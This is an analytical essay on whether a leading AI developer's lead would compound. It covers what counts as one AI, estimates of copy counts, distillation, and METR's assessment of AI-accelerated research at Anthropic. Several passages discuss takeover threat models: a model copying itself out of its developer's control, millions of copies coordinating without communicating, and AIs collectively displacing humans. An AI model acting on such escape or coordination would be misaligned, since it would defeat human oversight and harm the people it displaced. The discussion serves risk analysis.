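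Training also takes time, about three months for a new leading model according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. An AI could therefore double its capability every day only if it could improve without a full training run each time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time for each pass through the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero.

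Other delays favour the leader. Firms may have better AI internally than anything they have released. In the model from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals can observe a firm's internal progress only after a lag, and a longer lag lets the firm build a larger lead before they respond.

### When a lead feeds on itself

The first illustration keeps the leader's extra growth rate constant, however far ahead it gets. If a bigger lead instead makes the leader grow faster, we can set d to 1 + rx. With s at 2 and r at 1, the leader ends up 2.7 times as capable as the follower. With r at 1.9 it ends up 22,000 times as capable, and with r at 2 or above the lead grows without limit. A small change in either rate can therefore determine whether the lead levels off, and nobody can measure these rates nearly accurately enough to tell whether it will in AI.

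In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the think tank RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated competition between two economies under thousands of different assumptions, tracking the gaps in technology, in how widely each economy used it and in hardware. He found a similar split. In some simulations the follower copied enough to erode the leader's early advantage, while in others even a modest lead compounded until the leader dominated.

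Sytsma's leader could pull away even without AI that improves itself, by learning from the widespread use of its AI or by spending the profits on more hardware. The follower did much better if it acted while the gap was still small. Sytsma assumes that AI can perfectly replace human labour and that its owners keep control of it, so his results describe one economy dominating another, with people still in charge of both.

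Forethought gets a similar runaway lead from a simpler assumption, that a country grows faster the more it already produces. Its output at time t is then:

Y₀/(1 − cY₀t)

Y₀ is its starting output and c sets the speed. If c is 0.05 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, the larger one produces three times as much as the smaller after five years and 11 times as much after nine. The formula makes the larger country's output infinite after ten years, so it can only roughly describe the years before that.

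Trade weakens this argument because trading partners grow together. A country with 25% of world output couldn't outgrow the countries producing the other 75% if those countries traded with one another. It would first have to produce more than half of world output, or join a bloc that did.

Forethought considers spillovers a stronger objection. An American AI that designs better robots still needs factories to build them in, and many of the world's factories and skilled workers are elsewhere. If the AI instructs workers in a German factory, the new machines will be in Germany, where other people can study them. Dependence on others therefore gives the leader's partners a chance to learn as well as a share of the income. The essay tentatively concludes that the leading country in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology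 from spreading. It calls the same outcome for a single company less likely but "strikingly plausible".

### Bottlenecks and shared progress

Reinvestment can produce a runaway lead only if it is strong enough. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI already helps AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. By their rough calculation, that would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI capability that combines many tests, to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

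Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect at about 9% per point. They base this on reports from Anthropic engineers that AI had made them four times as productive, during a period when the company's best models gained 16 points. They think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit, which would make the true figure lower. But they also think the effect of each point is growing, so the condition might soon hold.

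Even then, a burst of progress could stall. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. No matter how much AI improves that process, it can't cut the total computing power by more than half. A leader that had already made the easy improvements would then be held back by the other process while its rivals caught up.

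Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers with slightly better technical skills could end up with far more power than others. This is plausible, but their model doesn't show it, because it describes AI progress as a whole and has no separate leader and follower.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models several developers and shows that they can start a self-amplifying process together when none of them could alone. Suppose an improvement at either of two labs leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements at the same lab and 0.4 at the other. Each improvement then leads to less than one more at its own lab but 1.1 across both, so the process is self-amplifying only for the pair. This is a mathematical version of what Hanson expected of the whole economy.

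Burtsev also simulated different ways of organising AI research. When labs shared little, they gradually drew apart, and the first to reach superintelligence took 6.1 years to get there from broadly human-level AI. When labs shared a lot, this took 2.8 years, even though Burtsev assumed they put in less effort. He chose the inputs for illustration, so the exact times mean little. But the mechanism is a reason not to treat spillovers as a safety measure, because sharing can keep any one lab from dominating and still leave everyone with less time to prepare.

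Spillovers might even let a follower take the lead. In *Parker Whitfill's Quick takes*, Whitfill imagines that OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A rival could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and pull ahead without having paid to develop the earlier models. Whitfill asks whether anyone has shown that OpenAI could prevent this, legally or technically.

OpenAI could keep GPT-8 to itself, but it would lose the income from selling it. OpenAI would also have GPT-8 before anyone else, so it could start on GPT-9 first. The rival would get ahead only if it finished GPT-9 sooner, perhaps by using the money it saved on research to buy computing power.

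## What counts as one AI: a copy, a model, a company's systems or all AIs?

Whitfill's example is about companies that own models. Grace compares an AI to a single mind, and Russell's gorilla problem is about intelligent machines in general. People call all of these "AI", but the comparison to one person in society fits some of them much better than others.

People rarely need to ask what counts as one person. In *The Pando Problem* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit gives the example of Reinhold Messner climbing Everest. Nobody asks whether Messner's body or his mind reached the summit, because the two went together. With some plants, the answer is less clear. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trees in Utah, growing from one root system. Each trunk looks like an individual, because the others stay standing if someone cuts it down. But by some estimates the whole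 grove is the largest single organism on Earth.

Kulveit thinks AI is often more like Pando than like Messner. Someone using a chatbot might be dealing with one conversation, the model behind millions of conversations, a series of models updated under one name, or "the AIs" as a whole. Even "the same model" is ambiguous, because one set of weights (the numbers a model learned in training, which determine how it responds) can produce several characters. Kulveit imagines that the weights behind Anthropic's Claude could also support a sneaky character called Fraud. Given enough examples, a developer could probably recreate Claude's character on different weights.

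The table leaves characters aside and compares four units by features that affect how much each resembles a person or a species.

| Unit | Weights | Memories of its work | Instructions | Owner | Most like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One running copy | One set | One | One set | One | A person |
| All copies of one model | Identical | Separate | Usually different | Often one developer | A family, but as large as a nation |
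| All systems a company runs | Several sets | Separate, but the company can pool many of them | The company can set them | One company | A firm |
| All AIs | Many sets | Separate | Often conflicting | Many | A species |

### One running copy

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) defines an agent as one continuously running session of a model. A copy in this sense has its own instructions and record of the task. Other copies don't learn what it finds out unless someone saves it and passes it on. A customer can hire the copy for an hour, check its work against another's and shut it down.

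A single copy is only roughly four times as fast as a person, if its words are worth as much as ours. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), users want at least 35 tokens a second, which is about 1,600 words a minute at three quarters of a word per token. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) puts human thought at about 380 words a minute.

Grace's argument fits a single copy well. The copy may be more capable than any person, but it has no money or legal standing of its own, and it has many peers.

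A copy resembles a person less once it can start other copies, and it might then be more like a department. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay in Science by James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, describes agents that split into several versions, give each a different subtask and then combine the results. An agent can get a team this way within seconds, as long as somebody pays for the computers, whereas a person has to find colleagues and persuade them to help.

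### All copies of one model

Identical twins are the closest human case to copies of a model. They share their genes as copies share their weights, and they have separate memories. But copies have much more in common than twins do, because the weights also contain what the model learned in training. Every copy starts with the same knowledge of chemistry, for example, which twins would each have to learn.

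In other ways the copies are less united than a family. They share no household or income, and most never communicate with each other. One copy might draft a contract for a buyer while another looks for loopholes in it for the seller.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers to compare the copies of a model to a nation. In a passage reproduced in *Counting AGIs*, he expects the computers that train a model to be able to run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The phrase conveys the numbers better than the family comparison does, but copies working for different customers don't share a government as a country's citizens do. Their developer can also change every copy's character at once by retraining the model, which no government can do to its citizens.

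Copies with the same weights don't always have the same owner either. When a developer publishes a model's weights, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with Kimi K2.6, anyone with suitable computers can run copies. Those copies are as alike as copies run by a single company, but nobody can direct or withdraw them all.

Kulveit thinks people in AI safety most often treat the model as the individual, for example when they ask whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's control. This combines the two comparisons. If all the copies count as one agent, that agent has a population, which no individual human has ever had. A takeover by one model would still be a takeover by a single agent, but that agent could do millions of things at once.

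Whether copies would act together is unsettled. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. It's hard to have a real fight, because you know too much about what each hand will do. He thinks AIs with similar training might likewise predict one another well enough to coordinate without communicating. But he warns that people who think of AIs as human-like can overestimate how stable and goal-directed AIs are. And Hanson expected even copies of the same person to quarrel.

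### How many copies could one developer run?

The number of copies depends on computing power, which researchers can estimate. The calculation below combines several of Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI at the end of 2025. It measures computing power in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip.

1. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which gives a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. About half of that capacity ran models for users, and the other half went to research and training. That leaves about 870,000 H100s for running copies.
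2. One of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips equals 2.53 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A rack holds 72 of them, so OpenAI had the equivalent of about 4,800 racks.
3. By then Nvidia had sold about 48,000 racks of this generation worldwide, ten times as many. Epoch AI estimates how many tokens a second all of them together could produce with Kimi K2.6, which is a large model. OpenAI could have produced about a tenth as many.
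4. Dividing by 35 tokens a second gives the number of copies that could run at once.

The answer depends heavily on how much text each copy has to keep in view.

| Text in each request | Tokens per second | Copies running at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens (ordinary use) | 2 billion | 57 million |
| 25,000 tokens (typical coding work) | 600 million | 17 million |
| 128,000 tokens (long coding sessions) | 50 million | 1.4 million |

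Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a benchmark in which Nvidia's GB300, the successor to the GB200, ran 57.5 coding agents per chip. At that rate OpenAI could have run about 20 million agents, which is close to the figure in the middle row.

Both figures are probably too high for OpenAI's best models. More than a third of its computing power came from older chips, which are far worse at this work. One of them, the H200, ran only 1.4 agents per chip in the same benchmark. If the older chips ran none, the estimate of 17 million copies would fall to about 11 million. OpenAI's models may also be larger than Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026, cost 7.5 times as much per token. Epoch AI guesses that about half the price of OpenAI's models is profit, while Moonshot sells Kimi close to cost. On that guess, GPT-5.5 takes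 nearly four times as much computing to run, and the estimate falls further, to about 3 million.

The Manhattan Project employed about 100,000 people. A developer with 3 million copies has 30 times as many workers, and because the copies can run nights and weekends, they can work as many hours as more than 12 million full-time employees. All the leading AI developers together have about 10,000 staff, according to Epoch AI, and the world's largest employer has 2.1 million.

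In 2025, Epoch AI used a different method to estimate how many human workers OpenAI's output would equal. It divided that output, which it put at about 19 trillion tokens a day, by the number of tokens a worker gets through. Counting every word of human thought, a worker gets through 240,000 tokens a day, which gives about 80 million workers. Using the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for programming tasks that take people an hour gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a central estimate of 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which divides a developer's computing power by a guess at the brain's, gives only about 100,000, roughly the workforce of the Manhattan Project.

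These numbers have grown since. OpenAI's spending on computing is rising about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, 3 million copies at the end of 2025 would become about 9 million a year later, for a model of the same size. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents was growing faster than its total computing power.

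AI systems cannot yet do everything people do, as Epoch AI stresses, so OpenAI could not necessarily have staffed 30 Manhattan Projects. It also has around a billion users to serve. But if it kept just 5% of 3 million copies for its own project, it would still have 150,000 copies working on it.

Grace's Manhattan Project argument is therefore much stronger against a single copy than against a developer, though the developer would still need to organise the copies and pass on what each learned.

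### Everything one company runs

A company that runs AI systems has managers who can decide what many of the copies work on, and it can pool much of what the copies learn. Like any other firm, it also has a bank account, a legal identity and human staff. Evans and colleagues point out that corporations already act as single agents in ways that no individual member fully controls.

Hanson usually had a company's systems in mind, and this unit supports his side of the comparison. Courts, competitors and suppliers can restrain a firm that gets too powerful. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of their hardware and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, so the number of copies they can run depends on their suppliers.

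Each developer also has peers. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. OpenAI's share of the total for the five was about 28%. If only the number of copies mattered, no company could have outnumbered the other four combined, though any two of the top three would have had roughly half the total computing power.

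Counting a company's systems as one AI also makes it less clear who would be dominating whom. If the company's managers used its AIs to gain control of a country, people would still be ruling other people. Russell worries about machines achieving their objectives against everyone's wishes, including the managers'. The same systems could be involved in both cases, so "one company's AI takes over" can describe either a coup or something more like the gorilla problem.

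### All AIs together

The world's AIs have no common owner, and many work for competitors. Humans have no common owner or commander either, so this doesn't weaken the comparison with a species. AIs share something more like a common ancestry. Kulveit notes that developers train today's leading models in similar ways and on shared data, and that the same attacks often work on all of them.

Kulveit compares this unit to European colonisers. Individual traders and settlers often acted without coordinating, and many shared no conscious goal. But they had similar incentives and beliefs, and together they transformed continents. The example suits the species-level argument, although the colonisers were partly coordinated, since many had royal charters and armies behind them.

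AIs are closer in number to a large nation than to humanity. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million of the most capable agents at once. Li and Bye calculate that these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. Models that need less hardware to run would allow billions of agents.

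AIs differ from a wild species in that people build them, power them and pay for their work. In that respect they are more like horses than like early humans, but unlike horses, they help to build better AIs.

This unit might also have abilities that none of its members has. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that have complementary skills but are not general individually. The agents could form groups, as people form corporations, or trade in markets, where prices combine information that no single participant has. Specialists may also be cheaper than one system that does everything. If the paper is right, someone who examined each model separately could wrongly conclude that no AI was near human level when the group had already passed it.

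Definitions of human-level AI can hide this possibility. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that every such definition reflects a choice about what is valuable, even when it is presented as technical. They draw on scholarship that treats intelligence as social. They also report disability advocates' complaint that standardised tests ignore how people perform within a broader social context.

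Two tests for AI show how a definition can settle in advance what counts as one AI, or leave it open. In the coffee test, proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar American home and make coffee. This tests one individual, so someone who has it in mind will naturally compare AI to a person. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the share of human jobs that AI programs can do acceptably. A thousand specialised programs could do well on that measure together, so it is little help in deciding whether there is one AI or a thousand.

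### Is advanced intelligence social?

Evans and colleagues go further than Tomašev's group and expect the whole future of intelligence to involve many minds. They think the idea that a single mind will improve itself to godlike power is almost certainly wrong. In their view, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, and not from improvements to individual brains. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the economy, so the system was in effect more intelligent than he was.

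Evans and colleagues find a similar pattern inside single models. When the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B work on a hard problem, their written reasoning resembles a debate among several points of view. The researchers report that this debate explains the models' greater accuracy, which they tested by deliberately encouraging the debate. Nobody had trained the models to argue with themselves, but the behaviour increased when they were rewarded only for correct answers.

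That is evidence about how good reasoning works, but it doesn't make one copy a society in the sense that matters here. The voices in the debate share the same weights, instructions and owner, so together they count as one AI, just as a person who weighs both sides of a decision is still one person.

The historical argument is a reason to doubt that one AI will rule everyone, but AIs could still collectively displace people, as humans displaced gorillas. Evans and colleagues expect eight billion people to share the world with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. They want people and AIs to work in the same institutions and check one another, much as a courtroom relies on the roles of judge and attorney regardless of who fills them. People would have to build such a society, and the plural nature of intelligence doesn't guarantee that they will.

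The network scientist Petter Holme answered the essay in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He thinks groups can be collectively stupid as well as intelligent, and he suggests that the two might now cancel out. If so, past collective intelligence produced the knowledge that AI learns from, but neither people nor AI agents would get much further. He mentions the diminishing returns in academic science as evidence that adding more minds doesn't always help.

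Holme doesn't claim to know that this is happening, and a complete standstill is hard to believe because AI continues to progress. The weaker version of his point is still useful, because three million copies with the same blind spots may contribute far less than three million independent researchers would.

He also thinks people should stop arguing from analogies with human society, because commercial pressure could soon make groups of AIs work quite differently. This objection would apply to comparisons with a firm or a nation as much as to comparisons with a person. But some of the features behind those comparisons can be checked directly, such as who instructs a group of copies and whether what one copy learns reaches the rest.

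## Do improvements in AI spread between developers or stay with one?

A company can arrange for copies of its AI to pool what they learn. It is harder to find out whether one company's discoveries reach another, because the leading developers now publish few of their methods and don't release some of their best models. Outsiders can most easily see how the released models compare.

### How long does a lead last?

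In the autumn of 2026, the lead in one index of AI models passed from Google to Anthropic within three weeks. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* that Google's model had moved to the top of its index on 28 October. Carbon scored nine points more than Google's previous model. By 17 November the firm ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked third when it appeared a day later.

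The race was similarly close on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September, Epoch AI had estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so five points equals about four months of progress. Yet eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

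OpenAI can't have done that by copying Fable 5.2, because eight days is far too short to train and test a new model. It must have been working on Astra for months. The tie shows that the two companies had reached about the same point, but it doesn't show that either had learned from the other. They could have used the same sources, hired each other's staff or found the same things at the same time.

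Developers who publish their models' weights are a little further back. The best of these open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by some months. A lag like this matters more when progress is faster. At 14 points a year, a model six months behind would score seven points lower. If that pace doubled and the lag stayed at six months, the difference would be 14 points.

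### How a rival gets hold of an improvement

A developer can learn a rival's method from a published paper, and can learn the parts that nobody wrote down by hiring one of the rival's employees. In both cases it still has to train its own model. If the rival publishes its model's weights, the developer can start from the trained model and train it further without knowing how it was made.

Improvements can spread through distillation, in which a rival developer sends a stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The rival needs access to the product, but not the model's weights or the method used to build it.

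Training on a stronger model's answers saves a rival developer a lot of work. Suppose a weak model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts and a strong one solves it half the time. Collecting 10,000 correct solutions to train on would take the weak model 10 million attempts and the strong one 20,000. The rival pays only for the answers because the strong model's developer has already paid for the long search.

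Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to train models on the outputs of American ones, partly to make up for American limits on the chips they can buy. It drew on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers were also training models on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

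People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each side has a motive for its answer, since American officials would like to credit American models and Chinese developers would like to credit their own work. The documents show that the practice is widespread, but not how many months it saves.

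Distillation also has limits that keep the follower behind. A student model learns only from the answers its developer requests, and only from models that somebody has made available. The developer can combine answers from several teacher models and add its own training, but copying answers doesn't show it how to build the next teacher model.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on the other side comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI models, had staff at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

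Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the main figures. METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

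Much of the public case rests on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it. But AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

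When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR offered explanations for the difference that don't require Anthropic to be pulling ahead of its rivals. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

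The redactions make METR's conclusion hard to check, but they are also evidence that Anthropic thought its rivals lacked some of this information and could use it. That fits both Hanson's view that improvements can spread between AI projects and Yudkowsky's view that a leading project would stop them from spreading. We can infer little from the redactions about how valuable the secrets are, because a careful company would also hide things that might save a competitor only a week or two.

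### Models that nobody outside can use

Public rankings leave out the models that a company uses only internally, and these made a visible difference in METR's assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. That reading no longer works once the internal models are included. Adding the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

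Outsiders also learned about the speed-up late. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Markus Brinsa compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. METR, which reviewed the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July were already past the company's early warning threshold. METR published this judgment in November, almost four months later.

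Fable 5.2's five-point lead also equals roughly four months of progress at the old rate. A company could gain and lose an internal lead of that size before any competitor saw it in a ranking. Equally, all the leading companies may be holding back models of about the same strength, in which case the public rankings are out of date but the order and the gaps are about right. METR could not see every company's unreleased models at once, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that even at Anthropic, METR did not have unrestricted access to them.

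### Cheaper training makes secrets more valuable

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of his company's pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with his own company's chart. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that laboratories rarely share such data. He also attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, although he thought computing power might be the most important resource for AI research.

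Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were then among the best in the world. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders' estimates of this computation had generally been too high. He admitted that publishing the number would put the company at some competitive disadvantage. He believed that Anthropic trained its models more efficiently than its peers, though he had no access to their data.

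Roughly calculated, 10²⁶ operations has become a small amount of computing. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, 25,000 H100s would take just under four months to do 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million at the end of 2025 and would have needed less than two days if it could have used them all.

Dozens of companies and governments could afford 25,000 chips, but most don't know how to train a leading model with so little computation. When training was mostly a matter of scale, a rival could catch up by spending more. The more progress comes from algorithms, the more a lead depends on keeping them secret, and the faster it could disappear if they became known.

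People who want to slow AI down noticed this at once. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion, opens by calling the news very bad for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. One such proposal would make algorithmic progress public, on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use it. A reader concluded that secret projects would be easier than the proposal's designers had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

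Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, was less worried. Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest ones may have used more. He thought that one of these, Fable 5.0, might have needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that newer methods might reduce the computation needed to match it to about a third of that. An outsider trying to match it would then need both 10²⁶ operations and the new methods.

Leaked methods may also help small projects less than large ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought discusses innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. He gives hypothetical figures for a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. It might make a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A small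 team that got hold of such a method might see a gain of only 10% and consider it unimportant, while a competitor with as many chips as the leader would get the whole benefit.

That pattern would produce a small group of large developers with similar capabilities, well ahead of everyone else. It makes a takeover by one small, isolated project less likely, but it would not protect people outside the group.

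### Do unpublished methods leak more slowly?

In the most obvious comparison, an unpublished method spread faster than a published one, even though secrecy ought to slow the spread. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in June 2017, and OpenAI released its first GPT model, which used it, a year later. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without publishing how it had done this. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later, in January 2025, along with its weights and a description of the training.

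This doesn't mean that secrecy makes ideas spread faster. Far more people and money went into pursuing the second idea, and DeepSeek may have started before o1 appeared. The approach was also only partly secret, since anyone who used o1 could tell that it thought for a long time and did much better at mathematics as a result. Competitors therefore knew that the approach was worth trying.

Reasoning models were a large, sudden and initially secret improvement, but they spread widely enough to affect the whole field, and their inventor did not remain the only leading developer. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning arrived at the leading laboratories. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.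 Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the trend for reasoning models is two to three times as steep as the trend for other models.

Secrets about how a company trains its models seem to last longer, because customers cannot see them in the product. For example, Nesov had guessed that one family of Claude models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and after Anthropic's announcement he cut his estimate by more than two thirds. Even a careful outsider who had published detailed estimates couldn't tell from the models or their prices how little computation Anthropic had used to train them. Rival companies may know more, since they can hire people who worked at Anthropic.

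A company can disclose its loss charts without giving away its methods. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) lists three successive Claude Sonnet models with nearly the same pretraining loss. Their scores on Anthropic's capability index were 130, 133 and 140. The improvement came from later stages of training, which the chart does not cover. A competitor could learn from the chart roughly how good Anthropic's pretraining was, but not how to reproduce it or what Anthropic did in the later stages.

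An unpublished method probably leaks more slowly if it leaves no trace in the product. The evidence for this is thin, because outsiders have not heard of the best-kept secrets. Still, it suggests that o1 is a poor guide to the spread of improvements in the research process itself, such as a better way for AI systems to run experiments. A company could use such a method for a long time before anyone else had reason to suspect it existed.

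### Scoring the forecasts of 2008 and 2011

Hanson and Yudkowsky made several predictions about AI development that people can now check. The table gives a rough verdict on four of them.

| Question | Yudkowsky's expectation | Hanson's expectation | Who was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will developers be able to reuse each other's improvements? | Rarely, because their designs differ too much | Often, because designs will converge | Hanson |
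| Will the leaders keep their methods secret? | Yes, if the methods matter | Only at the cost of having little to sell | Yudkowsky |
| How much computing power will AI need? | Little, given the right algorithms | A great deal | Hanson at first, less clearly now |
| How large will the leading projects be? | One small team could do it | Only a large community could | Hanson, with a big exception |

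Yudkowsky found it hard to imagine any two AI projects of 2008 trading what they had learned. He thought even two AIs with the same design would form concepts in what amounted to different languages. Hanson replied that most new technologies start in many forms and then settle on a few. Nearly all leading models now use transformers, and an improvement to transformers can help with speech and images as well as text. Developers can also attach a vision system to a language model without starting again.

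Yudkowsky was right that two language models trained separately by different companies can't simply exchange a skill by swapping pieces of their networks. Averaging two sets of weights works best when both models started from the same earlier model. Distillation avoids this problem because both models can read and write text, so a developer can train the weaker model on the stronger one's answers. Neither man gave distillation much attention in the debate.

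Until a few years ago, the evidence on secrecy also supported Hanson's view, because researchers at the large companies published most of their important ideas. They no longer do. When Hanson objected to secrecy, he did not account for companies that sell a model's answers over the internet while keeping the model to themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI earn a great deal of money this way without publishing their methods. But selling answers also makes distillation possible, so a company still has to choose between protecting its lead completely and earning money from it.

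In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that a well-designed mind of about human ability could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps on one from 1996. Hanson thought that AI advanced when hardware became cheap enough to use old methods on a larger scale. Events closely matched Hanson's description for more than a decade after 2012, as developers took neural networks, an old idea, and made them far larger.

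Kaplan and METR both attribute much of the recent progress to something other than larger training runs, which now favours Yudkowsky's position a little. But even a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which is small by the standards of 2026, would take a desktop computer doing 100 billion operations a second about 32 million years. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he was talking about running a finished mind and not about training one. It does show that the methods that worked were far from the ones he had in mind.

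No small team in a basement has built a powerful AI. The leading developers each employ thousands of people and use more than a million chips, and they train their models on the writing of a large part of humanity. This is much closer to Hanson's picture of accumulated work. But Hanson expected a capable AI to need thousands of separately built modules, whereas single companies now train one network that writes software, proves theorems and drafts contracts. Yudkowsky was closer on this point, because he expected general ability to come from a good design for learning.

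The AI industry now mixes features of the global and local scenarios that Yudkowsky described in 2013. Its designs are similar and its competitors are close together, as in the global scenario, but its leaders are few and publish little, as in the local one.

### When AI does the research

All the evidence about close races comes from a period in which people did most of the research. METR's assessment suggests that this period is ending, at least at Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, tried to work out what its main estimate implied. Her argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) has three steps:

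1. Capabilities grow through more training computation and through "compute multipliers", which are algorithmic improvements that make each operation go further. If total progress doubled while computation grew as before, the multipliers must have improved about two to three times as fast.
2. Finding multipliers takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments has not sped up, research labour must have risen by the square of that number, or about four to nine times.
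3. New ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labour still. Cotra's guess is about ten times, which is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's employees report informally.

Cotra stresses that the result is very uncertain. If it is about right, each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, which she thinks no amount of hiring could have achieved. If the trend simply continued, it would lead to superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration in that time.

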